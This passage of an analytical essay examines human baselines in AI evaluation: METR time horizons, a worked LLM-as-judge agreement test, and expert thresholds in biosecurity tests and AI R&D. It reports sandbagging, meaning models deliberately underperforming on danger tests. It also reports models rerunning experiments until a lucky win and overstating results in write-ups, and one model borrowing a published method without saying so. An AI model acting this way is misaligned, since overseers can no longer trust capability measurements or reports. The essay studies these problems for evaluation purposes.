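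Another proposal is to use human failures as a baseline. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than people do. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This baseline is closer to what most readers would understand by "human level", but it relies heavily on how hard people tried, because outperforming people who gave up is weak evidence of a model's ability. METR has played down its data on human success rates because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks.

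### Estimated times and very long tasks

In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for the newest models. METR acknowledges that it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, created 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, and had experts estimate how long each would take. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch. Those 96 tasks took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours.

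The paper describes this as an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the figures for the 96 tasks give 0.33 hours, or 24%. The 0.45 seems to come from subtracting the measured time for those 96 tasks from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks.

An overestimate of 24% would make a model's horizon 24% too long if it applied to every task. Leaving out failed attempts has an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. But estimates for tasks of an hour or two are a poor guide to estimates for tasks that take days, which people may well underestimate. The experts' attempts also revealed minor problems in 10% of the tasks they tried. The paper's account of this baseline gives no pass rate for the experts, however, so the best model's 24.0% on the full benchmark is hard to interpret.

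The same increase in human completion time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length had almost no effect on difficulty for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

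The kind of task can matter more than its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For some of the benchmarks, the human completion times were estimates not based on human attempts.

METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of tasks later narrowed such intervals, but in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

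METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The new tasks let METR measure stronger models, but they also make the results depend more on estimates that nobody has checked by timing people on the tasks.

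The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, for which METR can use other kinds of human baseline. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A single time horizon based on tasks that a program can grade would not reflect either result.

### When a model may replace a human judge

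Several of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which again raises the question of whether the model is as good as the people it replaces. Vidgen and colleagues checked their grader against 747 human labels, and it agreed with 98.5% of them. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a second expert would have agreed more often. On a more subjective task, a model might agree with people 70% of the time, and judging whether that was good enough would require knowing how often people agree with one another.

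Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators, who label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator and keep the others as the reference.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the absent annotator agrees better with the others. If they do equally well, the item counts for both.
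3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator (ρ_f), and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model (ρ_h).
4. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and easier to use.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

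Ties count for both sides, so they cancel out in the comparison, unlike in GDPval's "wins or ties" measure. The allowance ε works much like a non-inferiority margin.

In an invented example, Anna, Ben, Carla and an AI model each label 100 chatbot answers as harmful or not harmful. The three people agree on 70 answers, and the model gives the opposite label on 10 of these. On the other 30, one person disagrees with the other two. Anna is the one who disagrees on 5 answers, and the model's label matches the majority's on 4 of them. The model matches the majority on 6 of the 8 answers where Ben disagrees, and on 13 of the 17 where Carla does.

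When Anna is left out, the model agrees better with Ben and Carla on the 4 answers where it matched them and she did not. Anna agrees better with them on the 10 answers where the model differed from all three. The other 86 are ties, so ρ_f is (4 + 86) / 100 = 0.90 and ρ_h is (10 + 86) / 100 = 0.96, which puts Anna ahead by 0.06.

| Annotator left out | ρ_f (model) | ρ_h (annotator) | Annotator's lead | *p*-value if ε = 0.1 | *p*-value if ε = 0.2 |
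|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| Carla | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

The *p*-values come from a *t*-test. Anna's lead has a standard error of 0.037, so with an ε of 0.1 the test statistic is (0.06 − 0.1) / 0.037, or about −1.1, which is far from significant. After the correction for three tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below about 0.009, and Carla's is. The model therefore succeeds against one of the three annotators and fails the test with an ε of 0.1, but succeeds against all three and passes with an ε of 0.2.

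The right value of ε depends on how much the annotators cost. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The model in the example could therefore replace Anna, Ben and Carla if they were experts but not if they were crowd-workers, even if their labels were the same. This makes sense for cutting research costs, because replacing experts saves the most money. It would be a bad rule for safety decisions, because it allows the largest loss of quality in the work that most needs expertise. European drug regulators don't let an expected advantage widen the margin, and their approach would suit those decisions better.

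The model beats Carla mainly because she disagrees with her colleagues so often. But Calderon and colleagues point out that the model is less likely to pass if all the annotators often disagree with one another. The remaining annotators are then too inconsistent to show whether the model or the excluded annotator agrees with them more.

Like other tests without an independent reference standard, this one measures agreement rather than accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer.

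The test was tried on ten datasets with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o. With a plain prompt, no model passed on two of the datasets, which involved rating summaries and comparing chatbot conversations. Results could also differ within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on aspects of colour, such as counting the colours, but struggled with shape, such as judging whether the border was irregular. Someone who relied on the overall result could therefore use a model for a part of the task it does badly.

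In many AI evaluations, different people grade different items, so there is no fixed panel. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to this case. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the mixed group is non-inferior to agreement among people alone. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended most on the task.

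## Human experts as a danger threshold

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hopes that the model will fall short of human experts, whereas a hospital hopes that an AI system will match its radiologists. To rule out a dangerous capability, researchers have to show that the model is much worse than the experts. This reverses the burden of proof in a non-inferiority study, where researchers have to show that the machine is not much worse than people.

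### Ruling a capability out

The starting assumption should be that the model is dangerous. If *B* is the human bar, meaning the human score that would cause concern, and *M* is a safety margin, the hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: model's score ≥ *B* − *M*
- alternative hypothesis: model's score < *B* − *M*

A developer can rule the capability out only if the upper confidence limit of the model's score lies below *B* − *M*.

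Suppose experts score 60%, a model scores 40%, and the margin is 10 points. The developer then has to show that the model is more than 10 points behind the experts. The last two rows of the table treat the errors in the two scores as independent.

| Questions | Uncertainty in the experts' score | 95% interval for the model's shortfall, in points | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 6 to 34 | No |
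| 200 | None | 13 to 27 | Yes |
| 200 | ±10 points | 8 to 32 | No |
| 400 | ±6 points | 12 to 28 | Yes |

The model is 20 points behind in every row, but 50 questions are too few to rule out the capability. In the third row, the human baseline is too imprecise, although the test of the model is precise enough.

If a developer treats a model as dangerous only when it scores significantly better than experts, a smaller test makes every model look safer, which can give false reassurance. For example, if a model scores 70% on 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%. The model is therefore not significantly better than experts who score 60%, although it probably is better.

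The margin exists because tests can understate what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example in which a developer expects users to raise a model's performance to about 1.3 times its tested level within four months of release. To keep users' results below 60%, the upper limit in the test would have to be below 60 / 1.3, or about 46%. The model in the second row has an upper limit of 47% and would narrowly fail.

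### How the same flaws change direction

Most of the flaws described in earlier sections also affect danger tests, but with different consequences.

| Flaw | Test of a medical product | Test of a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human score too high | A good product may fail | A dangerous model may look safe |
| Human score too low | A poor product may pass | A harmless model may cross the threshold |
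| Model's score too low | A good product may fail | The test may miss a real capability |
| Model's score too high | A poor product may pass | A harmless model may cross the threshold |

A baseline set by the best of several experts is strict for a medical product but lenient for a dangerous model, which can perform nearly as well as most experts without reaching it. If the experts are tired or badly paid, they set a lower baseline, and a model reaches the danger threshold early.

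A company that sells diagnostic software wants a high score and will usually look for the best settings, while a company that wants to release a model has less reason to look for the prompts and tools that would reveal a dangerous ability. The model can also lower its own score by refusing to answer or by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

Triggering a threshold early is usually the less serious mistake, but safeguards that block dangerous requests also block ordinary biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

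### ABC-Bench and the experts who scored zero

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with biologists on three tasks that combine biology and programming. The biologists had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished, and could not use AI. Each model did each task ten times.

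Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table includes five of the eight models.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused | 0.73 |
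| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | Refused | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the models outperformed the median expert, but the median was an extremely low baseline. The published averages and percentiles imply that on Fragment Design about seven of the 12 experts scored close to zero, four scored about 0.75 and one had a perfect score. The human baseline for this task could therefore be roughly 0 (the median), 0.33 (the mean), 0.80 (the mean of the five who scored well above zero) or 1.00 (the best score). Kimi K2.5 scored above the first two and below the other two.

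With so few experts, percentiles are just as sensitive to small differences in score. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, which put it in the 58th percentile of experts, while another model scored 0.76 and was in the 92nd, because four experts had almost the same score.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their experts could have done better. A biologist would normally do some of this work with a dedicated design tool or by hand, not by writing a program, and several experts made coding errors. Pay came to about $40 an hour for anyone who used the full five hours. The time limit may also have held some people back, since experts averaged 4.9 hours per submission if the 175 hours they spent cover all 36 submissions, including two incomplete ones that the researchers excluded. The researchers recommend letting people use their usual tools, even when these differ from the model's. That would make the human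 baseline more realistic, but people and the model would no longer work under the same conditions.

The models' scores leave out refused attempts. If refusals counted as zero, a model that refused 60% of attempts and scored 0.90 on the rest would average 0.36, even though someone who found a way around the refusals would have a far more capable model than that score suggests. Leaving out refusals can also mislead, because a model may refuse some kinds of question more than others. Three models refused Screening Evasion every time, so the benchmark provides no evidence about how well they could do it.

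### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known dangerous-capability test with an expert baseline is the Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Test-takers get credit for a question only if they pick out all the correct statements. Virologists received questions from their own sub-fields, excluding any they had helped to write or review, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

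eWeek reports that the virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten all the experts before.

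The strict scoring makes these gaps look larger, so a doubled score could come from a modest difference in knowledge. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, a person who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions right, while someone who judged 85% correctly would get 44%.

The answer format can also hide progress. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the test in which only one option is correct, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. From the first result alone, a reader could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in virology.

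The reference standard is agreement among a few virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* acknowledges that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. The scores therefore measure agreement with a panel and do not show whose advice would more often rescue a failed experiment.

Whether a model beats every expert also depends partly on luck, because SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test. On another of its tests, the one expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered only two questions. Still, the model scored far above the average virologist, and better sampling is unlikely to reverse that.

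### What developers should report, and what they do report

*STREAM* asks developers to describe the people in a human baseline, as mentioned earlier, and also how they took the test. Developers should report:

- how much time participants had and how much they used;
- which resources they could use, and what motivated them to do well;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- any difference between their test and the model's.

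A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none and give readers something else to compare the score with. This could be another model's score, but the standard warns of a "ratcheting" effect. If each model only has to be little more dangerous than the last, the danger can reach an alarming level without any single comparison showing it. Small losses of accuracy add up in a similar way in medicine.

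Developers should also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert-level skill in the laboratory, so the easy test is useful for ruling that skill out. A model that scores higher might have the skill, but the developer would need a harder test to rule it in.

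*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the *STREAM* standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write *STREAM*, which came out after the model reports. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and none of the reports met the other seven. The criterion that matters most for a threshold is stating what results would have changed the conclusion about risk, and no report did this clearly.

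Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The researchers note that one comparison is unfair to the experts, because the virologists took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, readers of the original report could not have known that the model was near expert level on any of the tests.

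The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

### Novice, expert and researcher

Safety policies refer to several kinds of people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports on the model's tests and risks, refers to three kinds.

| Human reference point | What would cross the threshold |
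|---|---|
| Someone with basic technical training | The model could meaningfully help them make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) |
| A rare expert | The model could functionally replace the talent needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2) |
| Anthropic's researchers and engineers | The model could substitute for them, or AI could dramatically speed up research |

The third row combines the system card with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 5, which treats substitution and acceleration as separate tests. According to *STREAM*, as of 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI regarded an AI system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk, and both were concerned about AI helping novices make weapons.

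An expert's score on a test can't establish whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds. For CB-1, the expert baseline is a proxy, since a model that knows as much as an expert might give a novice the knowledge they lack. CB-2 requires a comparison with exceptional experts, who are so rare that a developer could hardly recruit enough of them for a baseline. SecureBio's World Class Bio test is meant to cover knowledge that only a handful of people have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it and beat nearly all the experts who took it, but this may only show that few of them had that knowledge.

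As models improved, expert baselines also stopped distinguishing one model from another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but later clearly outscored them on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once models outscore experts, another high score adds almost no new information.

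Anthropic has responded partly by treating the lower threshold as crossed. It judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. For the higher threshold, it relies on both tests and judgement. The contents list of its report on Claude Mythos Preview includes automated tests, questioning by experts, and two trials of how much the model helps people.

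These judgements are getting harder. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed another new model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". If the aim is to rule a capability out, real uncertainty about a threshold this serious is a reason to act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for general users, which provides some protection, but it doesn't describe them as a response to CB-2.

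Developers can also decide that a worrying result doesn't count. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had published them before it saw the score. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Revising a threshold can improve it, but readers also need the old version to check whether the model would have crossed it.

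### A published discovery as the human bar

Epoch AI set a different kind of human bar for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and an existing method to beat.

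OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Fable 5 was 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI would have overestimated both models if it had accepted those write-ups.

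Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra based its method on part of the published one without saying so. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can invent anything, and even with that advantage it did not match the original result.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. The result supports that view, but it would be a poor basis for ruling the capability out, because it concerns a single discovery and the human baseline was very high. People publish the ideas that work, so a published method is the best of many attempts by many researchers, most of whom would probably also fail to match it in a given project. A model could do as well as a typical researcher and still score close to zero. In TasteVal, where the baseline was the best of a few experts' attempts at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than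 the experts.

A company's research can also speed up before any model matches its researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic still considered Mythos 5.1 "well below" its own researchers and engineers. In its summary of tests on the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. But it also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

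On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows either kind of evidence. This is sensible for a danger threshold, because safeguards take time to prepare and a company that waits for proof may be too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can a test score. The filing also shows the limits of comparing models with human researchers, since a model that is worse than all of them at running a project can still double the pace of research if it writes code and runs experiments for everyone.

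### Does beating experts show real danger?

Critics of danger tests argue that a high score on written questions doesn't mean a model could help anyone build a weapon. An attacker would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and secrecy, and most tests cover none of these. Liu and colleagues partly agree. They write that a model can do most of ABC-Bench by writing code, and that the three tasks cover only some of the steps an attacker would need to take.

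The invented figures below show why both sides can have a point. Suppose a plan has six steps, all of which must succeed, and AI raises the chance of success on three of them from 50% to 90%.

| The three steps that AI doesn't affect | Chance of success without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Two at 50%, one at 1% | 0.03% | 0.18% |

AI makes success almost six times as likely in both rows. Someone who studies only the three steps would see the same danger in each row, but the absolute risk is 50 times lower in the second row. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the untested steps, so a better expert baseline for the tested steps won't resolve it.

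Some evidence suggests that skill on these tests carries over to laboratories. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write a program for a laboratory robot to carry out a procedure with a standard commercial kit. A human assistant relayed error messages to the model until the program ran, and all three experiments then worked. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, probably because of this feedback. The test had therefore understated what the model could do with modest help. But the procedure was routine, and the model had the kit's instructions.

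A more direct test is to give some novices access to AI and compare them with novices who don't have it. Researchers call the difference in performance uplift. In one experiment with eight biology benchmarks, novices who could use several leading models from 2025 did significantly better on nearly all the tasks. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, they scored about four times as high as the other novices. They also beat the expert baselines on several benchmarks.

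This answers the objection that novices wouldn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. An uplift trial can therefore understate the danger from someone better at using AI, and a test of the model alone can overstate the danger from a beginner.

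The experiment still measured answers to questions and problems, not laboratory work, where the evidence on how much AI helps is more mixed. Following written advice can require skills that a novice lacks, such as noticing that a cell culture looks wrong. Researchers can test this safely by having novices carry out harmless procedures that need similar skills, with and without AI. Such trials are slow, and the models they test may be out of date by the time the results appear. A finding of little uplift is also reassuring only if its confidence interval is narrow. If few novices succeed in either group, a trial could easily miss even a threefold increase in the success rate.
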